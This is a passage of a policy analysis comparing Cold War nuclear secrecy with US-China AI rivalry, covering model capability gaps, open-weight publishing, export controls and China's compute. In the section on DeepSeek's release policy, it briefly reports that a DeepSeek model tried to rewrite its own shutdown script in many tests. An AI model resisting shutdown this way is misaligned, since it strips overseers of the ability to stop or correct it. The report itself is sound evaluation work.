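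The first American satellite to return usable photographs of the Soviet Union flew the same month. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By that summer, satellites were photographing launch sites under construction. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), since published by the U.S. State Department. The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial force.

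On October 21, 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made the new assessment public in a speech to businessmen, which *Time* excerpted. He said the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first, and spoke of the "hard facts of United States nuclear superiority."

Khrushchev had concealed his weakness for about four years and gained little from it. His six-month deadline to the Western powers over Berlin passed without result because the NATO allies held together. Meanwhile, the United States expanded its arsenal, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, said that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case", and that the United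 States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

The bluff explains only part of the buildup. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric recalled that by February or March 1961 he and McNamara had concluded that the gap was in America's favor. Yet in his October speech, Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted more missiles in any case, and the Soviets could have expanded quickly. Khrushchev's boasts made it harder for anyone in Washington to argue for fewer.

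Soviet leaders were right to think that exposure was dangerous. The American estimate of September 1961 described the new Soviet missile bases as unprotected and highly vulnerable. That July, military and intelligence chiefs had presented Kennedy with plans for a preemptive nuclear strike. According to The American Prospect (1994), which published a record of the meeting, some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed that the United States would have enough missiles by late 1963 for a first strike to succeed. Kennedy did not carry out any such plan, but Soviet boasting had helped to justify the American missiles those officials were counting on.

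In 1962, after the sudden exposure of his bluff, Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of intercontinental missiles, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. If they are right, the exposure led him to take a greater risk than the bluff had been.

### Three inspections or seven

In negotiations on banning nuclear tests, Moscow did not want foreign inspectors traveling around its territory, though it was not hiding a shortage of tests. Wu's *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021) traces the dispute to a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva. The experts proposed a worldwide monitoring network that would have a good chance of identifying explosions above 1 kiloton in the atmosphere and above 5 kilotons underground. On-site inspections would settle doubtful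 cases.

Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. American critics of a ban also feared that the Soviets would muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern. The governments argued over how many inspections to allow and whether the host could veto one. They came close to a deal in 1960 and might have concluded it at the Paris summit, but the summit collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 on a flight meant to settle whether there was a missile gap.

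By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Moscow feared that inspectors would spy, and Washington feared that the Soviets would improve their weapons through secret tests. Two-thirds of the Senate also had to approve any treaty. Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. If three visits a year were tolerable, four more would hardly have ruined Soviet secrecy, and they would not obviously have caught many more secret tests. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so compromising on five might not have been enough for a treaty.

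The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Moscow kept foreigners out, but both American and Soviet laboratories could go on improving their warheads by testing underground. That outcome helps a state that is behind only if it can use the extra testing better than the leader can.

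A later episode supports the Chinese suspicion that strong states use demands for openness as a weapon. In the talks on limiting strategic missiles that began in 1969, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wanted a modest agreement. To satisfy American supporters of disarmament, he advised Nixon to propose something more ambitious first. Wu reports that Kissinger added on-site inspections to the proposal to make sure Moscow would reject it, which it did. The trick worked because Moscow's refusal was predictable, so a more flexible Soviet position might have embarrassed him.

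### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The 1972 agreement from those talks, known as SALT I, relied on each side's own satellites. Moscow gave the Americans no figures, so the negotiators worked from American data and used American code names for Soviet missiles. When an American general showed a map of Soviet missile sites, a Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see it. This secrecy no longer hid anything from the Americans or served a military purpose, but it persisted inside the Soviet government, much as Wu found in China.

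The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. Inspectors could check the declared numbers, watch the missiles being destroyed and visit declared sites at short notice.

Rough parity with the United States may have made it possible for the Soviet Union to accept inspectors in 1987, but it does not explain the timing. A state whose forces can survive an attack has less to fear from inspection, which fits the argument that transparency favors the strong. But the Soviet Union had reached parity long before 1987. In 1972, SALT I allowed it 2,347 long-range missiles on land and at sea, against 1,710 for the United States, and the Soviet Union kept refusing inspectors for another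 15 years.

Economic strain gave Soviet leaders a reason to want fewer weapons, and so to accept what an agreement required. But growth had already slowed in the 1970s, and the leaders at the time still walked out of the missile talks in late 1983, when American missiles began arriving in West Germany.

The timing fits the third explanation best. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in September 1986 his government accepted on-site inspection of military exercises in a European agreement signed in Stockholm. He dropped the demand that British and French missiles count in the talks, and in April 1987 he agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles. He wanted better relations with the West and money for reform at home, so the economic explanation partly accounts for his aims. Wu argues more generally that arms control is more a result of eased tensions than a cause of them.

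The terms of the treaty also made openness less risky, because revealing where a missile is kept does little harm if its owner is about to destroy it. Counting a force that was staying in service would have given inspectors information much more useful to an attacker. The United States, though richer and more open than the Soviet Union, was also reluctant to be inspected. Once the Soviets had accepted inspection, Washington narrowed its own demand for access to any suspicious site, partly because American intelligence agencies and defense companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

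### Iraq and its two audiences

Before the American invasion of 2003, Iraq was much weaker than any of these states and had a more complicated problem. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection, and said economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. An American-led team searched the country after the invasion, and its Duelfer report (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpiles in 2003.

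To get sanctions lifted, Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, needed to convince the United Nations that Iraq's banned weapons were gone. But he regarded Iran as his main enemy, and he believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. According to the Duelfer report, he therefore wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had them. If he told the UN the truth, Iran would learn it too.

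Saddam told his American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would react to his keeping inspectors out. Much of the evidence for this motive comes from interviews with Saddam and his officials in captivity, when they had reason to make their conduct look rational. Coe and Vaynman stress that Saddam also feared for his own safety, which would have given him a second reason to keep inspectors out.

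Iraq also could not easily prove that it had disarmed once it wanted to. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and its records were poor. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no stockpiles, but after years of Iraqi deception Washington gave their findings little weight. Satellite images could show a building but not whether it was empty. Greater openness in the 1990s would have strengthened Iraq's case, though it might not have prevented the war, because some American officials wanted Saddam removed whatever weapons he had.

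Iraq's ambiguity may have helped deter Iran, which did not attack, but no one can know whether Iran would have attacked otherwise. The ambiguity also brought on the US invasion, which Saddam most needed to avoid.

### Wu's lessons for China

Concealment helped the Soviet Union and Iraq only as long as outsiders had poor means of checking, and in both cases it gave a stronger rival grounds to assume the worst. Wu describes another example, which involved no boasting. In the 1960s the Soviets built an air defense system known as Tallinn near Leningrad. American analysts could not tell whether it could also shoot down missiles, so the United States developed decoys and missiles with several warheads each, and assigned more than 100 extra warheads to Tallinn and the missile defenses around Moscow. By the time the Americans established that Tallinn was only for use against aircraft, their military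 did not want to give up multiple warheads.

Wu concludes that China should be substantially more transparent about its nuclear forces, along the lines he proposed in 2016. He thinks secrecy creates needless suspicion and may even weaken deterrence. He considers well-designed transparency and verification more important than specific cuts in numbers. He cites seven former commanders of American strategic forces, who wrote in 2010 that inspections under the New START treaty with Russia gave them insight that satellites could not.

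But he rejects American-Russian inspections for a force that depends on concealment. The counting rules would not suit China either. They cover deployed warheads, and China stores most of its warheads separately, so its total would be close to zero. He suggests that Chinese officials first attend American-Russian inspections as observers and begin designing terms of their own.

This reading of the Soviet record is selective but reasonable. Moscow also signed its first agreements without admitting inspectors, and confidence in them came from satellites instead. China could do the same only where a rival can check its statements from outside the country. A published warhead total would be hard to check that way, so it would reassure American planners only if they were already inclined to believe it.

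### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Daley uses the test-ban dispute as a warning for AI agreements, but he limits the analogy to methods of verification. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, regardless of exactly how many weapons each had. A race for a permanent lead in AI may offer no such basis for restraint.

Photographs ended the belief in a missile gap because launch pads are easy to recognize, and the number of pads was close to the number of usable missiles. A large data center is also visible from above, but a photograph cannot show whether its chips are training a military system or answering customers' questions. However, outsiders can test an AI model once its developer releases it, while Americans had no way to test an SS-6.

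Exposure also carries a different danger in AI. An attacker who knew the location of every Soviet launcher might have disarmed the country in a morning. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to many places, so a rival could not destroy it by finding the data center where it was trained, though attacking the data center could still slow work on the next model. A rival that discovered a weakness in AI would be more likely to restrict access to technology. A government can tighten export controls in weeks, whereas the United States took years to build its missiles of the 1960s. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could therefore do harm sooner than the missile gap did, but a government that recognized its mistake could also reverse course more easily, since it would not already have 1,000 missiles in the ground.

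## How close are Chinese AI models to American ones, and why does China publish them?

On independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese AI models mostly performed about as well as the best American models had four to eight months earlier. Outsiders can measure this gap fairly well because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test these open-weight models.

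### Measuring the model gap

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months on this index. That gap is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

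CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. It used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from exam design, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally.

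CAISI reports capability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

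By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model is only about two months behind. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Private tests are a better guide because developers can tune a model to public ones, and public questions can leak into training data. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing any results. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions, so a faulty setup is unlikely.

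*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The table shows its results alongside CAISI's and those from two later assessments, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Beijing firm Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in June and August 2026.

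| Tester | Model | Field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 |
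| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The British institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed. It warned against drawing conclusions about other skills, and said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so comparing the two can't show whether the gap has widened again.

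Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the strongest American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated network. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none.

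### Why other figures look closer

The gap looks much smaller in percent than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University found the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that in October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, using LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best model from Anthropic, an American firm, scored 83.4. Strong models often score close together near the top of such tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were never more than three points apart, so a gap of a few percent on one test can coexist with a lag of eight months across many.

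Rankings can also change quickly. In late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, according to 박 (2026), *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. A month later it was 18 points behind, with 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. American firms had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightened access to chips and American firms made their models harder to copy. For models released in 2026, CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI measured lags of about eight months or less.

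### What the measurements leave out

Most of these figures compare models by release date, and developers do not release everything they have. Anthropic gives only selected organizations access to its Mythos Preview model. In CAISI's test on the Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The gap is wider if it includes American models that the public cannot use. Chinese firms may also be holding back better models, but outsiders cannot test those.

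A lag in months measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, but China may need more or less time than that to reach today's American level. UK AISI stressed that the open models had matched American models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models that had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It did not know whether open models would make the same jumps.

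The evidence since then conflicts. In November, investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited an unnamed American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. They concluded that China could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that in a test by A Security, an Israeli company, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the company tested the models inside its own product and included no Anthropic model, and finding flaws in small web applications is easier than carrying out a long attack. Epoch AI's figure of a six-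 to seven-month lag is a better guide to general hacking ability.

The lag of open models also differs from the lag of Chinese models. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the lag of open-weight models from any country behind closed ones since January 2026. Its seven-month figure is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, including a time when the gap was 14 months. If the best open model is Chinese, Chinese models lag no more than open models do on the same tests, and they lag less if a Chinese firm keeps a better model closed. If an American firm published a better open model, the open lag would shrink without any change in China's position.

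### What a published model reveals

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's help and Z.ai could not see the questions. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

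Testing a model is harder without its weights. British and American officials assessed Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, and they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

Published weights also reveal a model's design and size, and sometimes facts that another developer did not advertise. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding, as Japan's largest model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3.

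ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data, the code and the methods for preparing the data. Technical reports can supply some of this information, but the developer decides what to include. Outsiders can roughly estimate the computation used in the final training run, but they cannot tell from the weights how much went into experiments and failed runs, how many chips the firm has, or what models it uses internally.

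A published model therefore proves a minimum level of ability, but not that its developer could have reached that level alone. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, which costs less than developing the same abilities independently. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Several leading Chinese firms deny that distillation explains their progress.

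The committees were arguing for tougher measures against Chinese models, and part of their evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much of China's progress came from copying. If much of it did, China's models would be close to the American frontier, but its ability to advance without American models would be further behind. Whether Chinese progress slows under the new American defenses against copying will be some evidence of how much it depended on copying.

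### Why firms and the state publish

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese firms gave up revenue by publishing their models but gained trust, users around the world and well-known brands. They were newcomers competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and foreign customers had reason to be wary of sending data to China. Customers who run an open model on their own servers send nothing back to the developer, which cannot later withdraw the model. Chinese models can also cost less to use. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

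DeepSeek explained why it releases its models openly in a policy it published on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company said open release speeds up academic research, encourages innovation and lets outsiders inspect how its models behave. These are public justifications, but they fit a company that depends on its reputation among researchers.

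Recruitment is probably another reason Chinese labs publish their models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, writes that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do and have too little computing power to let researchers try many new ideas. Qian does not link this to open models, but publishing them may help these labs attract people who want others to use their work.

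The state's aims only partly overlap with those of the firms. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese policy has long treated development and security as equal goals. That month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Chinese government can use the organization to spread Chinese models abroad.

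Open models give the Chinese state influence it could not easily get by selling services. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and a model partly funded by the Japanese government are both built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The House committees call this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy, who described the approach as combining cheap exports with close ties that keep users dependent on Chinese technology.

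The Chinese government more likely adopted a practice companies had already started than planned it from the beginning. Webster notes that since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, observers had expected Beijing to force firms to close their models, yet firms kept releasing them. Homeland Security News Wire argues that in July the government gave political backing to models that already existed. The House committees also describe government funding, which could keep firms operating through losses without determining whether they publish their models.

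Publishing also lets China argue that American export controls have failed. On October 9, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Epoch AI and CAISI had measured a lag of several months, which would have made a weaker headline. But the argument doesn't depend on Chinese sources, because foreigners can run the models themselves.

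### What publishing costs

The most serious risk for China is that publishing strong models will lead Washington to tighten its controls, as in the denial case of the earlier example. Qian writes that people in Washington are still living in the "DeepSeek shock", and that several of them told her they wanted stricter controls to put the United States further ahead. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough, and she concluded that they wanted the largest lead possible. If she is right, Washington would have tightened controls even if Chinese firms had published nothing, so their openness harmed China less than the example suggests.

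The latest tightening of US controls was also caused by a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Commerce Department restricted how data centers rent computing power to Chinese customers after the scandal. China's gains can also be used to argue against controls. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said they raised questions about whether the restrictions were useful.

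Rivals can use published work without paying for it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot learn from one another's releases. This speeds up Chinese AI as a whole but makes it hard for any one firm to keep an advantage. Lea expects the Chinese industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because of a price war. American companies use the models too. The House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that American businesses were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate license.

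Publishing models openly also made accusations of copying more damaging to Chinese firms, because American companies were building products on those models. The committees recommended penalties for copying and better tracking of where Chinese models are used. Either measure would hurt a Chinese firm less if it had no American users.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. The Chinese government also faces the risk that someone could use the same models to attack China.

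### Are Chinese firms closing their models?

Beijing began moving to limit exports of AI models on October 16, 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export control list. The draft would require a license to export the weights of a large model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the training threshold, and that only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold. The ranking condition is much broader, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and counts measures such as safety and the number of calls from users.

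The draft would not close Chinese AI to foreigners. The commerce ministry said foreign users could still reach models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft also exempts weights that are already public, which gave developers a reason to publish large models before the rules became final. The public could comment until November 15, but exporters had to register such transfers from the day of the announcement. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke read the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

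Some Chinese firms have already become more cautious. In November Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, though it may simply want to earn more from the model. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before release. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon be capable enough to do harm. American firms restrict their most capable models for similar reasons, so China's caution need not come from rivalry with the United States.

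DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights, but its December policy requires a separate approval before it publishes a model's weights, even if it has already cleared the model for its own website. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. About a week before the policy, Concordia AI, a safety organization, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

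These changes are hard to reconcile with the slogan that transparency favors the strong. Chinese firms published most freely when they were further behind, and the state proposed restrictions after the gap had narrowed, particularly for the strongest models. Green and Long's work on secret weapons offers a better explanation, which is that states have more reason to hide a capability that others lack. A model several months behind the frontier contains little that American labs don't already know, but a leading Chinese model might contain methods worth protecting and could give hackers around the world a new capability.

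The draft would protect how a model works but still let foreigners see what it can do. That is like showing a missile's range while keeping its technical data secret, and unlike the ambiguity China defends about how many nuclear weapons it has. Foreign testers would still be worse off, because they would have to use the developer's own service, where the developer can watch their questions, filter the answers or cut off access. CAISI noted that its results might have been different if it had tested the Chinese models that way. If firms stopped publishing their best weights, Western estimates based on open models would also start to understate China's abilities.

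Blocking all foreign access to China's AI models would hide what they can do. The House committees cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, but the October draft leaves that access open.

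## How short of computing power is China, and what would it want hidden?

Estimates from 2026 put China's share of the world's advanced AI computing power at 10 to 15 percent and the United States' share at 72 to 75 percent. This gap is much wider than the one between the two countries' models. Outsiders also know its size less exactly, because they can download and test Chinese models but cannot count China's chips directly.

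Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI models, most of it from specialized chips in data centers. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. They divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, by the H100's. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit leaves out memory and software, which also affect how much work a chip gets done.

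### The size of the gap

A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the United States 75 percent of AI compute and China 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. By these figures, the United States has five to seven times as much AI compute as China. Google alone has computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

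ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at 2.8 million, after estimating each source of chips separately:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
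| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Adding rented chips raises the share to 14 percent. Estimates differ partly because only some analysts count rented compute. They also differ because smuggling is so hard to measure that the top of ChinaTalk's range is seven times the bottom. A separate ChinaTalk estimate worked backward from what Chinese firms need to train and run their models and reached nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only within a factor of ten.

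Other comparisons use misleading units. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. That ratio is only three to one because the projection counts the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules, the same as chips several times faster. CSIS also compared China's national target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) with 8,840 exaflops at five American labs. The resulting ratio of about 30 to 1 means little, because *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the Chinese target in 32-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding than 8-bit arithmetic, while CSIS credited each American chip with twice the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses.

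The Chinese government put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a speech quoted in a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article. The comment does not give the type of arithmetic. The figure would equal about 800,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 1.6 million in 16-bit, which the H100 does at half the speed. Even the larger number is a little below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, though within its margin of error. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

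CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match its American rivals, and thought it could probably keep up with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips. The Chinese sites that outsiders have measured are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use. It has the computing power of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a tenth of Colossus 2's, and could reach 388,000 in 2027.

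### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

China is also adding compute much more slowly than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured this way, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and would be 6 percent at the end of the estimate most favorable to Huawei. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100.

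China is short of computing power mainly because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese HBM and about 750,000 will use slower memory. The rest depend on the stockpile and smuggling.

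If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory makers expanded very fast, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia will make in 2028. Such forecasts can be wrong, as they were in 2022, when SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produced more advanced chips than experts had thought possible with its older machines.

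The practical gap also depends on the task. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much work as an Ascend 950DT when answering users' questions, which depends heavily on memory speed. In training, it does eight to ten times as much, because thousands of chips must constantly calculate and exchange results. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers also prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented.

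China has an advantage in electricity. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that after 2030 the United States will face power shortages that China won't. This is one writer's forecast, but Chinese companies are building on a large scale. The Ulanqab site already has 221 megawatts for its computers and is part of a planned 10-gigawatt project. Cheap power lets China run more of its weaker chips to make up for their lower speed, but China still has to produce those chips. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per word of output as Nvidia's GB300, so energy is not the main cost of using Huawei's best hardware.

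### The American chips China may buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has often revised the rules. In April 2025 it began requiring a license even for Nvidia's H20 chip. It eased that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20. In December, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

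Under a January 2026 rule, Washington reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to one million chips.

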